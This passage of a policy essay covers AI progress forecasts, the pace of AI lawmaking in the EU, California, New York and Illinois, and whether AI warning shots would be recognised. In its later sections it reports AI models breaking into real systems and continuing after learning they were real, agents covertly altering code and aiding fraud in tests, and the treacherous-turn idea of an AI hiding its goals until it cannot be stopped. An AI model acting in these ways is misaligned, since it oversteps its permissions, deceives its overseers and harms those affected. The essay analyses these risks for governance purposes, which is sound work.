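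Those figures are compatible with a fairly small increase in the pace of research. If writing code took up a third of a researcher's time and AI reduced that time to zero, the researcher would work only 1.5 times as fast, because the other two thirds would take as long as before. Larger gains require AI to help with the rest of the job, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

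Recent results in mathematics make it hard to maintain that AI lacks originality in general. Over the summer, OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of broad interest. In October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can efficiently approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

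Mathematics, however, has an unusual advantage, because a computer can check a proof. People had also chosen these problems and knew they were important. AI research is somewhere in between. A developer can immediately measure whether a script runs faster or a training method lowers a model's error rate, and AI should speed up such work a great deal. Deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves an expensive training run is much harder to practise, because developers never test most of the alternatives. How much of AI research can be measured so quickly may be the most important unknown in the dispute.

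### Forecasts in November 2026

Forecasts from that month range from less than a year to well over a decade. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than even the AI Futures Project had projected. In its scenario *AI 2027*, first published in 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of that timeline. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

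DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The term refers roughly to an AI that can do the thinking tasks an ordinary person can, a much lower bar than superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel cites progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

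Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in Patel's debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The second estimate matters more for policy. Major laws usually take years, so a one-in-five chance of such a short timeline is a strong reason to prepare now, even for someone who expects a long wait.

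These forecasts are about different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also less independent than they look, because most of the forecasters rely on the same few benchmarks and company disclosures.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

A feedback loop and a one-off improvement in tools would look the same for a while, but they should lead to different rates of progress in 2027. If Anthropic's rate of progress rises to three or four times the old rate without a matching rise in compute, that would be strong evidence of a loop. If it stays at about twice the old rate, or falls back, AI has probably given researchers a useful boost that harder problems are now offsetting. Progress across all developers also matters, because the lower figure of 1.4 leaves open whether the acceleration is specific to Anthropic or to how it measures its models.

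The test by Kirgis and colleagues would be far more informative with several dozen unpublished questions, the newest models, and graders who did not know which papers came from AI. If graders regularly accepted the AI papers, that would remove the best reason for doubting that AI can direct research. If they kept rejecting them while coding scores rose, that would suggest Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the gap between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones.

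Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Researchers could give some teams much more AI help with a fixed amount of compute, and others more compute with the same AI help. If the extra AI help made little difference, compute would be the main limit, and growth in AI labour could not set off an intelligence explosion by itself. METR could also repeat its randomised trial with each new model, preferably on tasks where participants have to choose what to work on.

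Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current models automate each, from 0 to 5. The lowest ratings matter most, because a few tasks that only people can do could hold back all the others. Internal records of the kind Naam used would show whether models are catching up on real work as well as on benchmarks.

AI companies hold most of this evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full METR report. A reporting rule of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend would be more useful in the long run. It could require every frontier developer to disclose confidentially each quarter how its internal models score, how much compute its researchers use, and which research tasks AI now does without help.

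## How long AI laws take and whether they can be made faster

A rule that makes frontier developers report on their internal models is useful only if a legislature can pass it in time. In 2025, California took less than nine months to turn a frontier AI bill into law. The EU took 39 months to pass its AI Act, and parts of it will not apply until August 2028, so the wait for the law to take full effect will be longer than the time it took to pass.

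### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few practices and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. The draft left out general-purpose models, although OpenAI had been offering one, GPT-3, to software developers for most of a year. Such models fitted the scheme badly because people can use the same model for almost anything. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, added a chapter on them during negotiations. The main dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

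| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts |
| December 2026 | Ninth ban applies |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
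| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products apply |

As of early December 2026, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models are in force, but the high-risk rules are not. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Emborg called them arguably the most significant part of the Act. They were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in products.

The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards were not finished. The Act sets general requirements, and a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026. Member states were also late in setting up enforcement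 authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, gives both delays as reasons and argues that keeping the old date could have significantly raised companies' costs.

Of the four delays, the longest in the EU was the wait for rules to take effect. The rules for high-risk AI in products took 39 months to make and will take effect four years after that. For general-purpose models, the two periods were closer in length. About 20 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the final law, and another two years before the Commission could fine a developer.

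### Eight months to postpone a law

The EU amended the Act much faster than it had written it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says lawmakers gave the amendment priority because of that deadline.

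This shows that EU institutions can act within a year, but they mainly postponed a rule. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the EU left those demands in place. People who want strict rules can object instead that each month of delay exempts more systems, because a high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.

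The amendment also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. It was probably easier to pass than a rule against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, because the harm was already happening, the victims were identifiable, and few politicians would defend the product.

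### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the main argument for acting early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and training compute, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

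Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report came out in June 2025. He signed the next bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. Most of California's delay therefore came from making the rule, after the governor had already agreed that the danger mattered. A warning shot in 2024 might have put more pressure on him to sign SB 1047, but it would not have settled which models the law should cover.

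SB 53 was also faster because it required less of developers. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to reduce opposition.

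New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time she had to decide on it (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and wanted it to follow California's law. She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bargaining lasted nine months after the legislature's first vote, and the law takes effect nine months after that. Counting the months before the first vote, making the law was the longest part of the delay.

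Illinois was much quicker. In May 2026, its senators replaced the entire text of a predatory lending bill with a frontier AI law. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records that the Senate passed this version, SB 315, on 21 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, a little over six weeks later. The longest delay comes after the signature. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, and its requirement for outside audits starts a year after that.

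The six-week figure understates the work behind SB 315, because a separate bill with the same name had already come before the Illinois Senate and the main ideas came from other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. Copying saves most of the time that legislators spend arguing over definitions. Legislators can still reject the compromises in the laws they copy, as Illinois did by requiring the audits that California dropped. But if the shared definitions turn out to be wrong, all three states will have to correct them.

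### What companies must report

The three laws give companies different deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that the deadline in Illinois is 72 hours.

| State | Main duties begin | Deadline for reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million |
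| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's shorter reporting deadline was a concession to legislators. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. The version she signed requires one when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. This matters because a company may need weeks to be certain what its model did.

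The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Three of the four kinds of incident in the Californian law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breakout like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Near misses are among the most useful warnings a regulator can get. An earlier draft would have captured more of them, but the Assembly committee's list of concessions includes limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm.

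### The federal order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order targets laws that would obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its stated aim is to avoid "50 discordant State ones". An executive order cannot by itself override a state law. That usually takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

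The order did not stop states from enacting AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. The order could still lengthen the last of the four delays, because a company that expects a court to strike down a law has less reason to spend money complying with it.

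The order's case against inconsistent rules has some merit, because reporting deadlines differ, but the shared template weakens it. California may also let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least as strict. A president can issue an order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke it just as fast. This order also set no safety rules to replace those it targeted.

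### How much AI changes while a law is written

Epoch AI estimates that newly added computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, it would grow about 20-fold in the 39 months it took to make the AI Act (39 ÷ 9 ≈ 4.33 doublings, and 2^4.33 ≈ 20).

Suppose instead that growth accelerates, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 9 months, the second 8.1, the third 7.3, and so on. Five doublings then take about 37 months, and the last two months cover roughly two fifths of a sixth. In all there are 5.39 doublings, which multiply the quantity by about 42. The general formula for the number of doublings, n, in a period of T months is:

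n = ln(1 − T ÷ 90) ÷ ln(0.9)

| Time to make the law | Growth at a steady rate | Growth if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 24 months | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 39 months | 20-fold | 42-fold |

Acceleration makes almost no difference to how much AI changes while a law is being made if the law takes a year, but it doubles the change if the law takes 39 months. A legislature that can act within a year therefore has less need to know whether AI-assisted research is creating a feedback loop.

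These figures are only an illustration. Using 20 times as much compute does not make AI 20 times as dangerous. Laws also do not lose value at the rate that compute grows, since a ban on fraud works whatever tools the fraudster uses. The accelerating case cannot continue for long, because its doubling time would shrink to zero after 90 months, and no real supply of chips could grow that fast.

### How compute thresholds age

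Rules with numerical thresholds go out of date fastest. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such thresholds can be measured in advance, and they let regulators avoid arguing about how dangerous each model is.

Progress undermines a fixed compute threshold in two ways. As chips become cheaper, more developers cross it, including some far behind the frontier. Orrick expects this to broaden the scope of California's law (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold.

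Suppose a hypothetical company uses 10²⁵ operations for its largest training run, a tenth of the Californian threshold. If it doubles its compute every nine months, it will cross the threshold after about 30 months. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for any given ability every year, then after 39 months a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with about a tenth as much compute. The law would then cover the first company's unremarkable model but would not cover a newer one as capable as those it was written for.

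Raising the compute threshold exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones. The revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties, even if they build something dangerous. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law. The threshold counts compute used for fine-tuning and other later training, which closes one loophole, but it doesn't count compute used to run a finished model, even though some models get better results with more of it.

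### Letting regulators change the rules

Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency change a threshold to keep it current. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power in response to opposition. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to make them.

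So California has kept democratic control over the definition, but changing it takes longer. The law also protects developers from sudden changes. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. A company can reasonably want to know the rules before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

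New York delegated more by letting a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act has not taken effect, so there is no evidence yet that the office will act quickly.

In the EU, Parliament and the Council can authorise the Commission to change "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts. The AI Act allows this for its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Emborg worried that wide delegation would weaken democratic legitimacy, but pointed out that either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or take the power back. This seems a good compromise, because it gives elected politicians a veto without making them negotiate every change.

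Delegation can loosen a law as well as tighten it. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to decide, by August 2027, which of the Act's duties it can limit for high-risk products that other EU laws already regulate just as strictly. Delegation saves lawmakers time partly by postponing such decisions, so makers of medical devices or toys won't know exactly which duties they will have until the Commission decides.

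### Review dates and temporary powers

A review date makes lawmakers revisit a rule but doesn't make them change it. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and the European Union's amending regulation cites this duty as part of the reasoning for its new ban on sexual images. But it also cites the spread of systems that produce such images, and public anger might have led to a ban without a review clause. California has not yet completed its first annual review.

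Expiry dates put more pressure on lawmakers, because doing nothing ends the rule. Under the 2026 amendment, for example, organisations that already check products under other EU laws may assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months without first going through the Act's own approval process. This should relieve a shortage of qualified assessors. But the exemption ends in January 2028, half a year before the high-risk rules apply to AI in products, so it mostly helps companies that seek an assessment early. A safety rule with an expiry date could similarly lapse just before it is needed if legislators set the date by guessing how fast AI will develop.

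### Stating the outcome

A law can also stay up to date by stating what companies must achieve and leaving the method to them. The EU's ban on sexual images works this way. Nobody may put a system on the market if it foreseeably makes such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, even if it was not built to make them. The regulation lists possible safeguards, such as filtering training data or blocking certain requests, but the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The legal requirement therefore rises as better safeguards appear, without any amendment.

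SB 53 is more flexible still. It requires large developers to publish safety plans but sets no particular standard for them, so each company can revise its plan as its models change. The risk, as with the companies' voluntary policies, is that a company writes a weak plan and fully complies with it.

The EU's experience with high-risk AI shows another drawback of outcome-based laws. The Act's general requirements do not specify how accurate or robust a hospital supplier's system has to be, so companies wanted detailed standards before the rules applied. The standards came late, which delayed the rules. Outcome-based laws can therefore move the delay from the legislature to a standards committee, where voters have even less influence. They work best when officials can easily recognise success or failure, as they can with a system that makes illegal images. It is much harder to tell whether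 a developer has adequately reduced the chance of losing control of a model.

### Technical staff

All these methods depend on officials who understand the technology well enough to use them. The amending regulation says the Commission should give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, enough permanent staff with technical expertise to work "within reasonable timeframes". It leaves the amount of funding to the EU's ordinary budget process.

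The same regulation gives the AI Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request to enforce the rules against an AI system. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, roughly doubles in that time. More staff could help the Office respond faster without any change in the law, and would do little to reduce companies' legal certainty. Emborg supported a stronger AI Office for similar reasons, including closer and more continuous contact with developers. Such contact would help officials learn about new capabilities sooner, though it could also make them too sympathetic to the companies they supervise.

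### Signs that governance can keep pace

Over the next 18 months, it should become clearer whether the EU can apply its high-risk AI rules on schedule. That would require standards bodies to finish the main high-risk standards well before December 2027 and lawmakers to keep the new dates. A second postponement would suggest that the EU can pass AI laws faster than it can apply them.

In California, the Department of Technology's first review is due by 1 January 2027. If it finds that the compute threshold is out of date, the Legislature could amend the law in its 2027 session, and the new definition could apply from January 2028. That would be quick for a legislature, but at the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about sevenfold in that year. If New York's new office could make a similar correction in three months, the length would grow about 1.6-fold in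 that time. Comparing how the two states respond to the same change in the technology would provide better evidence about delegation than anything available now.

Incident reports could also show whether the law has sped up noticing and responding to incidents. It will have done both if companies have reported incidents that the public had not heard of and officials have acted on them before a similar incident happened elsewhere. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed. But the summary will be anonymous and combine many cases, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators would probably need to ask the office for the dates of each step, from a company's discovery of an incident to any resulting change in a rule or safeguard.

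## Whether warning shots would come in time and be recognised

A legislature that can pass an AI law within nine months still needs a reason to start. When California's governor signed SB 53, he had already accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. Politicians who have not accepted this may need an AI failure to persuade them. In that case, the speed of their legislature matters less than when the failure happens and how they interpret it. AI safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether a truly dangerous system would give any warning.

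### Why smaller failures should come first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* gives the standard argument for gradual progress. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and people will put it to use. Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would still be faster than any in history, but AI would have large, visible effects, including failures, for years before any system could overpower humanity.

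Weaker systems should produce the first failures. Many developers will train many models, and some will combine bad goals with poor judgement. The first model to try something drastic will probably overrate its chances and therefore fail. In the online exchange about how high to set the bar for a warning shot, the questioner doubted this, expecting AI to pass quickly from being too weak to frighten anyone to being too capable to fail at taking over. Christiano asked in reply whether the same is true of people. Hardly anyone could take over a country, but a great many people could kill others or badly frighten the public.

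How much warning this gives depends on the rate of progress. Suppose, as in the earlier trigger example, that the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person 400 hours, and that failures start to alarm people at 25 hours (both numbers are invented).

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ alarming level)

The dangerous level is 16 times the alarming one, which is four doublings. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the warning time is 28 months. At METR's newer rate of one doubling every 129 days, it is 17 months, and if progress then became twice as fast, it would be about 8.5 months. The prepared government, which needs seven months to respond, would be in time in all three cases, while the unprepared one, which needs 30, would be late in all of them.

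A single new model that jumped four doublings would leave no warning time. In the METR results quoted earlier, the largest step from one model to the next was about one doubling.

### The treacherous turn

A system that hides its aims might give no warning even if progress were gradual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, because it understands better what they want to see. Once they can no longer stop it, it acts on its real goals.

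Bostrom added that experience could mislead people. In his scenario, early systems cause accidents because they are clumsy, and each smarter version causes fewer. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they still believe it when a system becomes smart enough to deceive them.

In the invented example, suppose models learn to hide their aims once they can manage 100-hour tasks. At METR's newer rate, people would see alarming failures for about eight months, then none for another eight months before the danger began. Developers could easily conclude during the quiet period that they had fixed the problem.

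Christiano's view is closer to Bostrom's than it first appears. He gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that AI systems would all want to take over the world, in which case the only frightening event would be a failed takeover. He thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate the other failures until only patient, treacherous ones remained. The earlier failures would then serve as warnings only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them.

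In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the early failures will be alarming enough. On the book's companion site, they point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Models might therefore do nothing unambiguously alarming while they are still weak enough to be safe. The incidents of 2026 count against the strongest version of this claim, since models broke into real companies' systems when they were nowhere near able to take over. The incidents are less informative about Bostrom's treacherous turn, which requires concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

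### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

People who notice a danger may still do nothing about it. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, citing experiments in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were waiting. According to the copy of the essay on Longterm Wiki, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting.

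Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm makes leaving less embarrassing because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thought that no event would do the same for human-level AI, and that experts' sense of how far away it is would not help much. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later.

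Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, strongly agreed with about half of the essay but not with its account of alarms. She thinks alarms are rarely how people escape danger, even in actual fires. More often, evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few brave people call the problem early. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter partly supports her view, because it let each signer see that many colleagues shared the same worry, which is much of what an alarm achieves. But some signers stayed anonymous, so speaking up evidently still felt risky.

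### MIRI's eight criteria

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, by MIRI researchers, lists eight conditions that an event would have to meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence.

The event must be likely, meaning plausible on present evidence. It must also be timely, happening while people can still prevent the larger danger.

A warning shot must be visceral enough to make an impression. MIRI contrasts two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents. A 2015 attack on Ukrainian energy companies cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it led to petrol queues and panic buying, and the White House became directly involved.

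A warning shot must be sudden, because people get used to slow change and never all notice it at the same moment. It must also be unexpected, because someone who fully predicted an event has no reason to change their mind when it happens.

MIRI's next criterion is that people attribute the event to AI, correctly or not. The event must also produce a backlash against further AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Finally, a well-formed response must be available, with well-placed advocates, because governments in a crisis often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. MIRI leaves this last criterion out of its grades because it depends mostly on preparation, not on the type of event.

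The backlash criterion is the most debatable, because it builds MIRI's preferred outcome into the definition of success. MIRI requires a backlash because it thinks only a halt would be enough. If licensing or compulsory audits would be enough, a warning shot could work without making anyone hostile to AI, just as investigations of air crashes have made flying much safer without turning passengers against aeroplanes.

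### How MIRI grades possible events

MIRI rates several kinds of event on each remaining criterion as a pass, a fail or uncertain. The table gives its main reasons.

| Event | Reasons it might work | Reasons it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | AI's role is hard to establish; a severe pandemic could leave governments unable to act in time; people may want more AI for medicine |
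| AI in military command | Already in wide use | Secret and gradual; armies find it useful |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Footage would shock people | Gradual; people may blame the police or the robots' makers |
| Much better drone software | Could impress security officials in a demonstration or in combat | May look like normal progress and attract more investment |
| AI-aided attack on infrastructure | Likely and disruptive; AI's role can be fairly easy to detect | Few observers would be surprised; people may respond with AI defences |

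MIRI concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. A reader could accept MIRI's facts and still judge several of these events differently.

In the pandemic case, MIRI gives much weight to the difficulty of proving that AI helped. By its own criterion, though, suspicion would be enough, and a frightened public might blame AI even on weak evidence. In grading the military cases, MIRI assumes that the systems work well and please the armies that use them. A mistaken strike that killed many civilians might have the opposite effect. MIRI may also be wrong that few people would be surprised by attacks on infrastructure. Security experts have predicted such attacks for years, but a legislator who has never followed the subject could be astonished when one cuts off the water supply.

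The chance that at least one of several possible events meets all seven graded criteria can be much higher than the chance that any particular one does. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, which may be a good reason not to wait for that particular event. If there are five such events, independent of one another, the chance that at least one meets all seven criteria is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%.

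Neither figure is realistic. Sudden events tend to be visceral too, so the criteria overlap, and a public that ignored one event would probably ignore the next. A list of requirements can also make a useful warning look less likely than it is, because several events that each fail could together succeed. MIRI accepts that there may be many steps towards effective governance instead of one decisive shock.

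### Habituation

Repeated warnings can lose their effect. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly said that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares name a general pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*. In this pattern, the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and other people correctly dismiss it. Afterwards nobody can easily raise the concern again, even when the technology has improved enough to justify it.

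Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is a similar case. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, recalls that people found its threats funny because it obviously could not carry them out. Microsoft treated the threats as a bug to patch, users made songs and jokes about them, and similar behaviour in later models was no longer news. Gwern compares this reaction to laughing at a small child who coldly threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow out of it, but nobody has equally good reason to be confident about AI.

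Near misses can reduce caution in the same way. When people break a safety rule and nothing bad follows, they come to treat the breach as normal, which accident researchers call normalisation of deviance. Challenger's nine safe flights had this effect on NASA's engineers. Gwern thinks this normalisation also explains why investigators of major accidents find so many earlier signs. Hindsight probably accounts for part of that, since people look harder for near misses after a major accident than when none has happened.

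### Blame placed elsewhere

People can take an event seriously and still blame something other than AI, as in Elmore's imagined hospital disaster. The company that knows most about an incident often has an interest in the less alarming explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter to Congress that Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, has criticised. In it, Anthropic said that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

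Both explanations were partly right. A misconfigured test connected the models to the internet, but that does not explain why they carried on despite evidence that the systems they had entered were real. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour itself misaligned. An investigator who stops at the first sufficient cause will tend to miss AI's part in an accident, because accidents nearly always involve a human mistake too.

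Sometimes nobody notices an incident when it happens. One of those four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. That seven-month delay equals the prepared government's entire response time in the earlier example.

### Disagreement over meaning

Two people can also agree that AI caused an event and draw opposite lessons from it. By Gwern's definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot that time, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug. Gwern therefore argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't committed to changing their mind after any particular event. Gwern infers that there will be no warning shots.

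A standard rule of probability makes the first part of this argument precise:

odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the event if it is not)

Suppose two ministers agree that a certain near miss is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. The first, who had put the chance of danger at 50%, should now put it at 80%. The second, who began at 5%, should move only to about 17%. The event may change the first minister's policy and not the second's, although both have reasoned correctly. If the second minister instead thinks the near miss was an ordinary bug, equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, it should not change that minister's estimate at all.

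Gwern is right that no event is a warning shot for everyone. But it is too strong to conclude that there will be no warning shots, because the same near miss did persuade the first minister. People can also agree beforehand which events would count and what they would do, as in a trigger-based rule. They would then find it much harder to dismiss such an event as a minor bug, because they would have signed a document naming it as a reason to act.

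People may agree that something must change but disagree about what. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI model into helping to make a weapon. AI companies might respond that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to see through it, and that they should build smarter models. A disaster can also lead to a policy that has little connection to its cause. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some American officials already wanted to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government were already prepared to push for one.

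### Test results as warnings without harm

A test can show dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, and it is clear which model was responsible. In high-stakes simulations, for example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found AI agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Such findings do well on MIRI's criteria for timing and attribution but badly on visceral impact. Sceptics can also call the scenarios contrived.

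Convincing examples are hard to collect. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered a bounty for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 submissions. Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity challenge with internet access.

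A warning from tests can be subtle, as Anthropic's assessment of its own models shows. In August 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

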